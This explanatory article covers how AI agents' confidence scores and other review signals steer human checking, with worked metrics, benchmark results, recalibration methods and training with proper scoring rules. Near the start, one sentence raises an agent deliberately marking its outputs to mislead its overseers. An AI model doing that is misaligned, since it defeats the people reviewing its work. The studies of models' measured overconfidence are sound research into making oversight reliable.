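# How AI agents signal uncertainty, novelty and complexity, and how those signals direct human review

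## What a review signal is and how its quality is measured

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task over several steps. It searches records, calls other programs, runs calculations and returns a finished piece of work. Organisations now run agents on customer requests, computer code, invoices and medical records, and the agents often finish more work than staff can check. Organisations commonly respond by attaching a review signal to each output, which is a mark that helps decide whether, when or by whom the output is reviewed. The signal can be a number, a warning or a short label, and it is useful to the extent that it directs people to the outputs that need review.

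Review signals deal with honest mistakes and difficult work. An agent working against its overseers could mark its outputs to mislead them. Defences against that are a separate subject.

In a clinical audit, for example, an auditor may want to know whether an intensive-care patient developed an acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. To answer, an agent has to find the patient's baseline creatinine (a blood measure of kidney function), the time of the scan and the later readings, rule out long-term dialysis, apply the clinical standard and cite its evidence. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 750 audit cases built from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified hospital records. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) then took the confidence percentage that each of 16 agent systems wrote on its reports and simulated a process that let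 through reports at or above a threshold and sent the rest to a clinician.

Without any review, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were right about equally often, on 72.8% and 72.5% of cases. To reach the same 76% reliability target, GPT-5.4 needed a clinician to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed one for 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per thousand audits. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that review resolves 90% of the cases it receives, and no clinician took part in this step. They attribute the gap to the percentages the models gave, because Sonnet 5's better separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

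### The kinds of mark

A confidence score is an estimate of how likely an output is to be right. If the agent gives the score when asked, as in the audit study, it is called stated confidence. An operator may also compute a score from the model's internal probabilities or from repeated answers.

A novelty flag marks an input as unlike the cases on which developers trained or tested the system. The system's track record may not apply to such an input. For example, an audit agent with a long run of good results on adults' records might report 95% confidence on an infant's record, and a reader couldn't tell from that figure that nobody had ever checked the agent on infants.

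An exception tag gives the reason a case needs a person, such as a missing document or a failed tool, so the reviewer knows what to do. A complexity label estimates how hard the task is, or how much effort its review will take, which helps a manager decide who should get the case and how long to allow. A complexity label is a poor substitute for a confidence score because a long, difficult audit may well be correct, and short audits can contain errors.

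These marks can conflict even when none is faulty. The audit agents choose among four verdicts: yes, no, indeterminate for lack of data, and indeterminate because of medical ambiguity. An agent can be quite sure, and correct, that a record lacks the data to settle the question. Chatrath and colleagues therefore count a correct "indeterminate" as a success and separate it from the decision to send a report to a clinician.

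### Ambiguous tasks and missing knowledge

Low confidence has more than one cause. Researchers call uncertainty *aleatoric* when it lies in the task, as with an instruction that has several valid readings, and *epistemic* when it comes from gaps in the model's knowledge. A search or a better document can fill a gap in knowledge, but a search can't show which of two March reports a client meant if the request fits both.

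*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) pairs ambiguity with a request for clarification, and missing knowledge with retrieval (looking the fact up) or deferral. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) instead recommends abstention for ambiguity. That makes sense where there is nobody to ask, but an agent working for a known client usually has someone to ask, so clarification looks like the better default. The line between the categories is also less clear for agents. For example, an unreliable data service adds noise from outside the model, but Lin and colleagues point out that the agent can often reduce it by repeating the query.

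The audit benchmark makes a related distinction between two kinds of "indeterminate" verdict. Of the 750 reference verdicts, 123 are "lack of data", where someone with access to the missing files could help settle the matter, and 27 are "medically ambiguous", where the case needs a specialist's interpretation even after a full review. All 16 systems deferred too rarely. Chatrath and colleagues found that each gave definite verdicts on cases that called for deferral at a higher rate than it deferred on cases with a definite answer.

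A single score cannot show this distinction, and ambiguity also makes the score itself worse. For *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 sets of three related questions. One version had a single correct answer, another accepted any of several answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and the third lacked a key detail, so the only correct response was to ask for it. They ran 16 ways of scoring uncertainty on five models and measured how well each score ordered the outputs for rejection, on a scale where 0 is random order and 1 is perfect order. Stated confidence reached 0.611 on the single-answer questions, but only 0.262 on the questions with several valid answers and 0.422 when the researchers mixed underspecified questions in with the single-answer ones. All 16 methods scored lower in both of these conditions than on the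 single-answer questions alone.

If a question has $N$ equally good answers and a model spreads its probability evenly over them, each one gets $1/N$. An uncertainty score equal to the negative logarithm of that probability is then $\log N$, which grows with the number of good answers even though all of them are right. On an underspecified question, by contrast, the model settles on one reading and answers it fluently and consistently, so the measured uncertainty stays low. A reviewer who followed such a score would spend time on questions that simply have many good answers and miss the ambiguous ones.

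These were short factual questions to GPT-4.1 and four older open-weight models, none of them reasoning models, so the size of the drop may not carry over to current agents, though the mechanism seems likely to. There is also some evidence that marking ambiguity separately is worth the effort. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), adding information about ambiguity to an uncertainty score improved error prediction for every model and dataset tested, although part of the method needs training data with ambiguity labels.

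### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a system produces $n$ outputs. Let $p_i$ be the confidence score on output $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the output is right and 0 if it is wrong. The standard measures of a signal's quality use only these values, so their results all depend on how "right" is defined. When Chatrath and colleagues gave credit only for correct verdicts reached without prohibited shortcuts, accuracy fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points and the systems' ranking changed.

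Calibration is agreement between confidence and outcome. Of the outputs that carry 80%, 80% should be right, and likewise for every other value $q$:

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid p = q) = q$$

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the outputs into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

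$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The result depends on how the evaluator draws the bins, and Lin and colleagues note that this can change which method ranks first. Developers seldom publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public technical reports of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found none. They present this as an illustration, not a full survey, but an operator who wants the figure will probably have to measure it.

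Discrimination is how well a signal ranks right outputs above wrong ones, whatever its numerical values. The common measure is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right output and one wrong output at random, and bet that the right one has the higher score; AUROC is how often the bet wins. Ties get half credit, a convention that *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) spells out:

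$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p_i > p_j \mid y_i = 1, y_j = 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p_i = p_j \mid y_i = 1, y_j = 0)$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC because a model's stated confidence may rank answers well even when it is badly calibrated.

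In the audit study, AUROC ranged from 0.563 to 0.711, which is better than chance but not by much. Across the 16 systems, AUROC had almost no relation to accuracy (a correlation of −0.12). Qwen-3.7-Plus had the best AUROC, but only 66.4% of its verdicts were right. Small differences in AUROC deserve some caution. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), GPT-5.5 ranked 200 cases by the probability of a violation finding with an AUROC of 0.851 and a 95% interval of 0.80 to 0.90. Sonnet 5's lead over GPT-5.4 in the audit study, 0.681 against 0.601 on 375 cases, is not very large compared with an interval that wide.

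The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

This score combines calibration with discrimination. Lin and colleagues cite Murphy's 1973 decomposition of it into a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating easy cases from hard ones, plus a term that depends only on the overall share of right outputs.

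Once an operator sets a threshold $t$ and accepts everything at or above it, two more quantities describe the result. Coverage is the share of outputs accepted without human review, and selective risk is the error rate among them:

$$\text{coverage}(t) = \Pr(p \ge t), \qquad \text{selective risk}(t) = \Pr(y = 0 \mid p \ge t)$$

Raising the threshold can never raise coverage. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) points out that it is not guaranteed to lower selective risk either. If a system makes one systematic mistake with high confidence, a stricter threshold removes good outputs and keeps the mistake. The area under the curve of selective risk against coverage (AURC, lower is better) summarizes all thresholds, but it improves with plain accuracy as well as with good ranking.

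The wrong-answer exposure ratio in *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the share of all wrong answers that remain unreviewed when reviewers can check only a fixed number of answers.

### Two systems with the same accuracy

Suppose two systems each produce 100 outputs, 70 of them right. System A attaches 70% confidence to every output, so its ECE is zero. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense use the same case to show that perfect calibration does not reveal which individual answers are right. Every comparison between a right and a wrong output is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5, and a reviewer with time for 40 outputs might as well choose them at random. On average, those 40 will contain 12 of the 30 errors.

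System B attaches 99% to 60 outputs, of which 55 are right, and 90% to the other 40, of which only 15 are right. Its accuracy is 91.7% in the upper group and 37.5% in the lower one, so

$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times |0.917 - 0.99| + 0.4 \times |0.375 - 0.90| \approx 0.25$$

That is severe overconfidence. To calculate AUROC, we compare every right output with every wrong one, which gives 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs. The right output has the higher score in 55 × 25 = 1,375 of them. Another 55 × 5 + 15 × 25 = 650 are ties, which count half and add 325. The AUROC is therefore 1,700 / 2,100, or about 0.81. A reviewer who checks the 40 lower-scored outputs finds 25 of the 30 errors.

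The last column of the table shows System B after an operator has replaced its two numbers with the accuracy of each group.

| | System A | System B | System B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence values | 70% | 99% and 90% | 91.7% and 37.5% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.253 | 0.140 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Errors found in 40 reviews | 12 (expected) | 25 | 25 |
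| Selective risk in the other 60 | 30% (expected) | 8.3% | 8.3% |

Both ECE and the Brier score favour System A over the uncorrected System B, although System B is far more useful to a reviewer. In Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, System B's score improves by 0.070 because it separates the cases and worsens by 0.113 because its numbers are inflated. The operator can correct those numbers using a record of past outcomes, as long as new cases resemble the old ones. System A gives every case the same value, so correcting that value would still leave a reviewer unable to sort the cases.

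### When the number itself matters

Ranking is therefore enough for choosing which of one system's outputs to review. The reviewer starts with the lowest-scored output and works upward until time runs out, so it doesn't matter whether the lowest score is 90% or 37.5%. Even a threshold doesn't need calibrated scores if the operator picks it from observed error rates, as Chatrath and colleagues did on half of their cases before testing it on the other half.

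Problems arise when scores from different systems share a queue. If reviewers pool the 200 outputs of Systems A and B and check the lowest scores first, all 40 reviews go to System A, because its 70% scores are lower than System B's 90% scores. Those reviews find 12 errors on average, while the group with 25 errors goes unchecked. This happens even though pooling preserves the order of each system's own outputs, because the two systems' scores do not mean the same thing.

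A score must also be calibrated if it is used to compare costs, as in the rule that *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* derives for weighing the cost of a review against the expected loss from an error. Park and colleagues likewise require calibrated risk for their review scores to be read as expected utility. Suppose a review costs 1 unit and always catches the error, and a missed error costs 5. At a stated confidence of 90%, the expected loss from accepting an output is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, less than the cost of a review, so the operator accepts all 40 of System B's lower-scored outputs. These contain 25 errors, which cost 125 units, whereas reviewing all 40 outputs would have cost 40.

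## Asking a model how confident it is

The simplest way to get a confidence score from a model is to ask for one. This needs no access to the model's internals, so operators can do it with any commercial system. Whether the score is reliable enough to use in a rule for human review depends on the model, how the operator asks, and any later correction to the score.

### Ways of asking

The most common approach is to ask the model for a percentage alongside its answer. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ends each multiple-choice question with an instruction to return a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100. The instruction defines 100 as complete certainty and 25 as a random guess among the four options.

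An operator can also ask the model whether its answer is right after it has finished. In a method called P(True), the operator gives the model the question and a proposed answer, then reads the probability it assigns to "true" as the next word. This requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which many commercial services withhold.

A verbal scale uses words instead of numbers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) offered models seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" and converted them to equally spaced numbers, so that "somewhat high" counted as 67%. The researchers chose this spacing, and a different one would change the calibration results.

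A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picking one, and repeating. It produces the "85" in "85% confident" the same way, and nothing in this process forces the number to match how often such answers are right. The numbers also reflect habits of human writing, such as rounding. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that 91.4% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models on one test were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Rounding also produces ties, where different answers get the same confidence figure.

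A model's confidence score may describe a different answer from the one it delivers. In *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) audited a system in which several agents discuss a mathematics problem. Each agent first submits a short structured answer with a confidence score, and the most confident agent then writes a message to the others. In the main test, the message gave a different answer from the scored one in 20.4% of 9,436 cases. An operator who wants a score for the delivered work should therefore ask the model how confident it is in that text.

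### The early work, 2022 and 2023

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, introduced P(True) using models of up to 52 billion parameters, far weaker than today's. The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and calibration improved with size. But replacing one option with "none of the above" significantly reduced both accuracy and calibration. On open questions, the models could tell their right answers from their wrong ones better than chance, and they improved when the prompt also showed several other answers from the same model.

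Two later papers turned from token probabilities to probabilities that the model writes out. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report that Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) showed training can teach a model to write probabilities that track its accuracy. They also report that Tian and colleagues (2023) found that, for models trained to follow instructions, written confidence was better calibrated than the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. This second finding is a large part of the case for asking a model how confident it is.

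### Confidence in an answer and confidence on a question

Asking a model how likely a given answer is to be right is different from asking how likely the model is to get the question right. Kadavath and colleagues studied both. For the second, they trained an extra output on the model to predict P(IK), short for "I know", from the question alone. P(IK) is the probability that the model will answer correctly if it tries.

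A predictor trained on trivia could partly separate the mathematics and coding questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong, but its probabilities were badly calibrated on those new tasks. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a document relevant to the question. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged that such a predictor might be learning how hard a question is in general rather than what this model knows. But when they compared two models of similar ability trained on different text, each predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's, so general difficulty doesn't seem to be the whole explanation.

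Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, give the distinction a precise form. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can produce a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Let $\mu$ be the share of attempts that would succeed over an unlimited number of tries. *Response calibration* compares a score with the correctness of one particular answer, $Y$, which is 1 or 0. *Capability calibration* compares it with $\mu$. If an operator gives a question the fixed score $s$, the two squared errors are related by

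$$\mathbb{E}\left[(s - Y)^2\right] = (s - \mu)^2 + \mu(1 - \mu)$$

The last term is the variance of correctness between attempts. It has nothing to do with the quality of the estimate $s$.

Suppose a model gets a certain question right in 60 of every 100 attempts. A confidence of 60% is then a perfect estimate of its capability on that question. But if every answer is given 60% confidence, the expected Brier score is 0.24, and the confidence doesn't distinguish the 60 right answers from the 40 wrong ones. Confidence that takes each answer into account can do better, for example by falling when the answer contains an arithmetic error.

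Capability confidence measures how difficult a task is for a particular model. Before work starts, it helps a manager decide which system or person should take a task or how many attempts to pay for. Someone reviewing finished work needs to know how confident the model is in its answer. Yang and colleagues divide the uses in much the same way.

The accuracy of capability confidence varies widely between models. Yang and colleagues asked three open-weight models how likely they were to answer a question correctly before they tried it, and estimated the true success rate from 100 sampled answers. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the mean squared error was 0.058 for gpt-oss-20b but 0.409 for Qwen3-8B, which is worse than the 0.280 expected from scores drawn at random between 0 and 1. An operator can't assume that a method that works on one model will work on another.

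### How good the stated numbers are

ConfidenceBench, by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, tests models' confidence in particular answers using 200 private multiple-choice questions. The questions fall into four groups of 50: spatial reasoning, precise calculation, word-for-word recall of well-known texts, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular Madrid kiosk on a particular day. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered every question three times. When a model refused or gave an unreadable reply, the researchers entered a random answer at 25% confidence. A human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question.

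Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the fifteen models did worse. This baseline is slightly odd for a model that gets most questions right, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. A more demanding baseline is a system that states its own overall accuracy $a$ as its confidence in every answer, as System A did in the earlier example. Its Brier score is $a(1-a)$, shown in the last column of the table.

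| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with one constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

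Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same Brier score, but Opus answered fewer questions correctly, so its confidence figures contributed more to its score. The figures from Sonnet 4 and Flash-Lite were worse than giving the same confidence for every answer. Flash-Lite was one of the newest models in the test, so recent models do not always give good confidence figures. In the GPT-5 family, the Brier score was 0.141 at the low reasoning setting, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at the high one. The last two are too close to separate, given how much the scores varied between runs.

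The good results probably overstate the models' ability somewhat. A quarter of the questions were unanswerable by design, and a model can easily separate these from the rest by recognizing the type and giving 25% as its confidence. Unanswerable cases in ordinary work are rarely so easy to spot. Developers have released newer flagship models since the test.

#### Hard and easy questions

Michael and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance and tested 11 models, including GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, while their average accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on the harder logic problems from a law-school admission test, where accuracy averaged 58.6%, but nearly all of them were underconfident on the easier school-level science and reading comprehension questions.

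Question sets usually differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, in which difficulty is the main thing that changes. Each question gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculate the true probability from US life tables. For each age within that range of the guess, they multiply the chance of surviving to that age by the chance of dying at it, then add up the results. They can then compare the stated probability with an exact one, whereas an ordinary question offers only a right or wrong outcome.

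Average confidence was 34.2% with the 1-year window, where the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% with the 20-year window, where the true probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose with the true probability, but by too little. Psychologists have long known this "hard-easy effect" in people, and Michael and colleagues give it the same explanation in models: if confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it changes less than accuracy does when the difficulty changes.

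The effect was much weaker in the five reasoning models. For each 10-point rise in difficulty, overconfidence grew by about 1.7 points in those models and by 7.3 points in the six chat models. The correlation between stated and true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. LifeEval is an unusual task, however, and a model can easily tell from the numerical window how hard each question is. An agent reading a contract or a medical record has no such cue.

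The hard-easy effect is a problem for any operator who uses one confidence threshold for all work. A model may give 80% confidence for both a hard case and an easy one, but its answer to the hard one is more likely to be wrong, so errors among the accepted outputs will tend to be in the hard cases.

#### A model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. Chat systems mark each message as coming from the user or the assistant, which is the model's own role. The researchers put the same answers in each role and asked the models how likely the answers were to be right. They used six open-weight models and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

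Confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's role than when it was in the user's. The average difference was 15.8 percentage points with P(True), 18.1 with percentages and 26.8 with the verbal scale. Only one of a question's four options can be right, so their probabilities should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total ranged from about 135% to 243% in the user's role and from about 198% to 315% in the assistant's. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences between the roles of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points for the three methods.

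The main experiment is somewhat artificial because the researchers put all four options into the assistant's role in turn, so at least three quarters of the model's "own" answers were ones it would not have chosen. But the gap also appeared on tests without a list of options, including school mathematics problems, where it averaged 10.1 points when confidence was given as a percentage. The chat format marks which text is the model's own, information that the early base models in Kadavath and colleagues' work did not have.

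The remedy takes little effort. The operator pastes the finished answer into a new user message and asks the model how confident it is in that answer. This lowered ECE in nearly every comparison. It is less clear that it helps a reviewer choose between outputs, because lower confidence scores need not change the ranking. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues generally saw no clear separation between the confidence given to correct and incorrect answers, so it would be sensible to check AUROC before and after the change. The remedy also doesn't address the source of the overconfidence, which in these experiments was mostly the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

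### Correcting the numbers afterwards

An operator with a record of past confidence scores and outcomes can learn a map from stated confidence to observed accuracy and apply it to new outputs. The standard maps differ mainly in how flexible they are. Two of them use the log odds of the stated confidence $c$, $\text{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$.

*Temperature scaling* divides the log odds by one number, $T$, chosen to fit the record:

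$$\text{logit}(c') = \frac{\text{logit}(c)}{T}$$

A $T$ above 1 pulls every score towards 50%. For example, with $T = 4.35$, a stated 99% becomes 74% and a stated 90% becomes 62%. No positive $T$ can move a score across 50%, so temperature scaling could not have corrected System B's scores in the earlier example, where outputs marked 90% were right only 37.5% of the time.

*Platt scaling* adds a second number, which shifts all the scores up or down:

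$$\text{logit}(c') = a\,\text{logit}(c) + b$$

For System B, $a = 1.21$ and $b = -3.18$ turn a stated 99% into 91.7% and a stated 90% into 37.5%, the accuracies observed at those levels. A stated 100% has infinite log odds, so the operator has to cap it at a value such as 99.9% before using either method.

*Isotonic regression* assumes no particular curve. It replaces each score with the accuracy observed at that score, but never gives a higher score a lower corrected value. Suppose 60 of 100 outputs marked 80% were right, but only 50 of 100 marked 90%. The higher score has the lower accuracy, so the method merges the two groups and gives all 200 outputs 55%. Without a fixed curve, the method can fit past results closely, but it needs more data because it also fits chance variation in a small sample.

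Jiang and colleagues applied temperature scaling and isotonic regression to 23,391 answers from gpt-oss-120b to olympiad mathematics problems. The model's stated confidence averaged 79.0%, but its accuracy was 51.8%. They fitted each method on half of the problems and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves.

| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.278 | 0.302 | 0.721 |
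| After temperature scaling | 0.142 | 0.242 | 0.722 |
| After isotonic regression | 0.008 | 0.208 | 0.720 |

The ECE of 0.008 depends partly on the choice of bins, and it rose to between 0.028 and 0.047 when Jiang and colleagues used bins with equal numbers of answers. Even so, the correction improved calibration considerably. Before it, a confidence threshold of 70% accepted 75% of the answers, and only 59% of those were right. After isotonic regression, the same threshold accepted 14%, and 91% of those were right.

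AUROC hardly moved, just as correcting System B's numbers left its ranking unchanged. That matters more when the ranking is weak to begin with, as it was when Jiang and colleagues tested a second model, gemma-4-31B-it. On biology questions, isotonic regression cut ECE from 0.438 to 0.008 but raised AUROC only from 0.537 to 0.540. On mathematics, the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.440, which means wrong answers tended to have higher scores than right ones. Isotonic regression cannot reverse an order, but it can give misordered scores the same value, which raised AUROC to 0.530, close to chance. ECE fell from 0.443 to 0.001.

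A single map can also hide differences between kinds of work. In the gpt-oss mathematics test, the ECE of the stated scores rose from 0.10 on the easiest problems to between 0.31 and 0.41 on the harder half. A map fitted to all the problems corrects the average, so it will probably set confidence too low on the easy problems and too high on the hard ones. An operator with enough records can fit a separate map for each type of case. Refitting a map when the model or the prompt changes is also wise.

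### Training a model to state honest probabilities

If recalibration can't improve a weak ranking, the developer may be able to train the model to produce better confidence scores. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Developers commonly set the reward to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer.

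#### Why a squared penalty works

Suppose the model also states a confidence $c$, and the reward is $1 - (c - Y)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let $p$ be the true probability that the answer is right. With probability $p$ the penalty is $(1-c)^2$, and with probability $1-p$ it is $c^2$. The expected penalty is therefore

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = c^2 - 2pc + p = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

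and the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[1 - (c-Y)^2\right] = 1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on $c$. That term is zero when $c = p$ and lowers the reward for any other value, so the best policy is to state the true probability. If $p$ is 0.7, the average reward is 0.79 for stating 70% and 0.70 for stating 100%.

Without the square, the reward would be $1 - |c - Y|$, which would encourage exaggeration. A model with a 70% chance of being right would earn 0.58 on average by stating 70% and 0.70 by stating 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if honest probabilities give the best expected score, and the Brier score is one example.

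A proper rule for confidence is still not enough when the model also chooses the answer. Under $1 - (c-Y)^2$, a model could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state 0%, and collect the full reward of 1. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore put the reward for correctness in place of the constant:

$$R = Y - (c - Y)^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

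The best confidence to report is still $c = p$, but the expected reward is now $p^2$, which grows with the chance of being right. An honest answer with a 70% chance of being right gets 0.49 on average, compared with 0 for a deliberately wrong answer marked 0%.

Some proper scoring rules can't replace the squared penalty here. Damani and colleagues point out that the logarithmic score, also a common choice, has no upper limit on its penalty and can favor wrong answers. Under that score, a model that has a 50% chance of being right and honestly states 50% confidence gets $0.5 - \ln 2$ on average, or about −0.19. It would do better to give an answer it knows is wrong and state 0% confidence, which scores 0.

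#### What the training gained

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA that require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. They tested it on new questions of the same kind and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics. For comparison, they trained another model on correctness alone, and they trained a classifier to estimate whether that model's answers were right.

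| | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

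After training on correctness alone, the model's ECE on HotpotQA was the same as its error rate, 0.37, and its AUROC was at chance. A model that wrote 100% beside every answer would get the same figures. Adding the calibration reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point, but it produced scores that tended to rank correct answers above wrong ones. Recalibrating identical scores could not do this. The AUROC gain carried over to the other datasets, but the calibration gain did so only partly, and an ECE of 0.21 is still too high for a rule that weighs consequences. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics problems instead, ECE on such problems fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

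A later attempt on a different model was less successful. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied the same reward to Qwen3-8B, a model already trained to reason. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. The trained model's accuracy differed by 39.1% between Math500 and MinervaMath, two sets of mathematics problems, while its average confidence differed by only 9.7%.

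Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the scores that the model writes before this training begins. In Qwen3-8B and two other models, fewer than 5% of responses gave a confidence below 50%, even though many were wrong. Wang and colleagues show that, because reinforcement learning can only reward what the model produces, it encourages or discourages a confidence value in proportion to how often the model writes that value. A score of 30% that appears once in a thousand responses therefore has almost no chance of being reinforced, even when it is accurate. The model can still improve its average calibration by shifting between a few high values. The contrast with the earlier study may also be partly due to the data, because a missing paragraph in a HotpotQA question is a visible reason for doubt, and mathematics problems offer nothing so obvious.

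Their solution is to train the model on examples before the reinforcement learning. For each question they sample 50 responses and give each one a target, which is the average of the question's success rate and the response's own correctness (100% or 0%). If 30 of the 50 are right, the success rate is 60%, so right responses get a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%. The target combines capability confidence with confidence in the answer. They select equal numbers of responses for each target value, so that the model trains on low scores as often as high ones, and they train it to reproduce the reasoning only from correct responses. Across 16 benchmarks and five reinforcement-learning methods, this training lowered calibration error and improved discrimination, while accuracy stayed about the same.

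All of this training requires judging every answer. A program can check a mathematics result or a short fact, but people would have to judge much professional work. An operator who buys access to a finished model cannot retrain it, so they can only reword the question and recalibrate the confidence it reports.

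## Reading uncertainty from probabilities, repeated samples and activations

An operator can also estimate a model's confidence without asking it for a number, either from the probabilities it computes while writing or from how much its answers to the same question vary. An operator who runs the model can also read its activations, the internal values it computes on the way to each word. These methods differ in cost, in the access they require and in the errors they can help detect.

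### Token probabilities

The probability of a whole answer $s$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities that the model gave its $N$ tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log P(s \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Here $s_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before token $i$. Every extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1, so long answers get low probabilities even when they are good. Ten tokens at 90% each give a total of 35%, and forty tokens at 90% each give 1.5%. The usual correction is to divide by the length:

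$$\bar{\ell}(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Converted back to a probability, this average is 90% for both answers.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that length normalization has some practical success but little theoretical justification. It improved error detection in nearly all the translation and speech-recognition tests in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020). On mathematics problems, however, *TokUR* (2025) found that it lowered AUROC, and that length alone was a competitive signal when shorter solutions were treated as more reliable. Longer solutions have more steps that can go wrong, so normalizing for length probably removes useful information.

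Averaging can also hide one low-probability token in a sentence of high-probability ones. *Language Model Cascades* (2024) describes this problem in systems where a small model passes hard questions to a larger one. Suppose a 20-token sentence gives a drug dose. If the dose has a probability of 30% and the other 19 tokens have 99% each, the average is about 93%. A sentence in which every token has 93% gets the same score, so the score doesn't show that the most important token in the first sentence is very uncertain.

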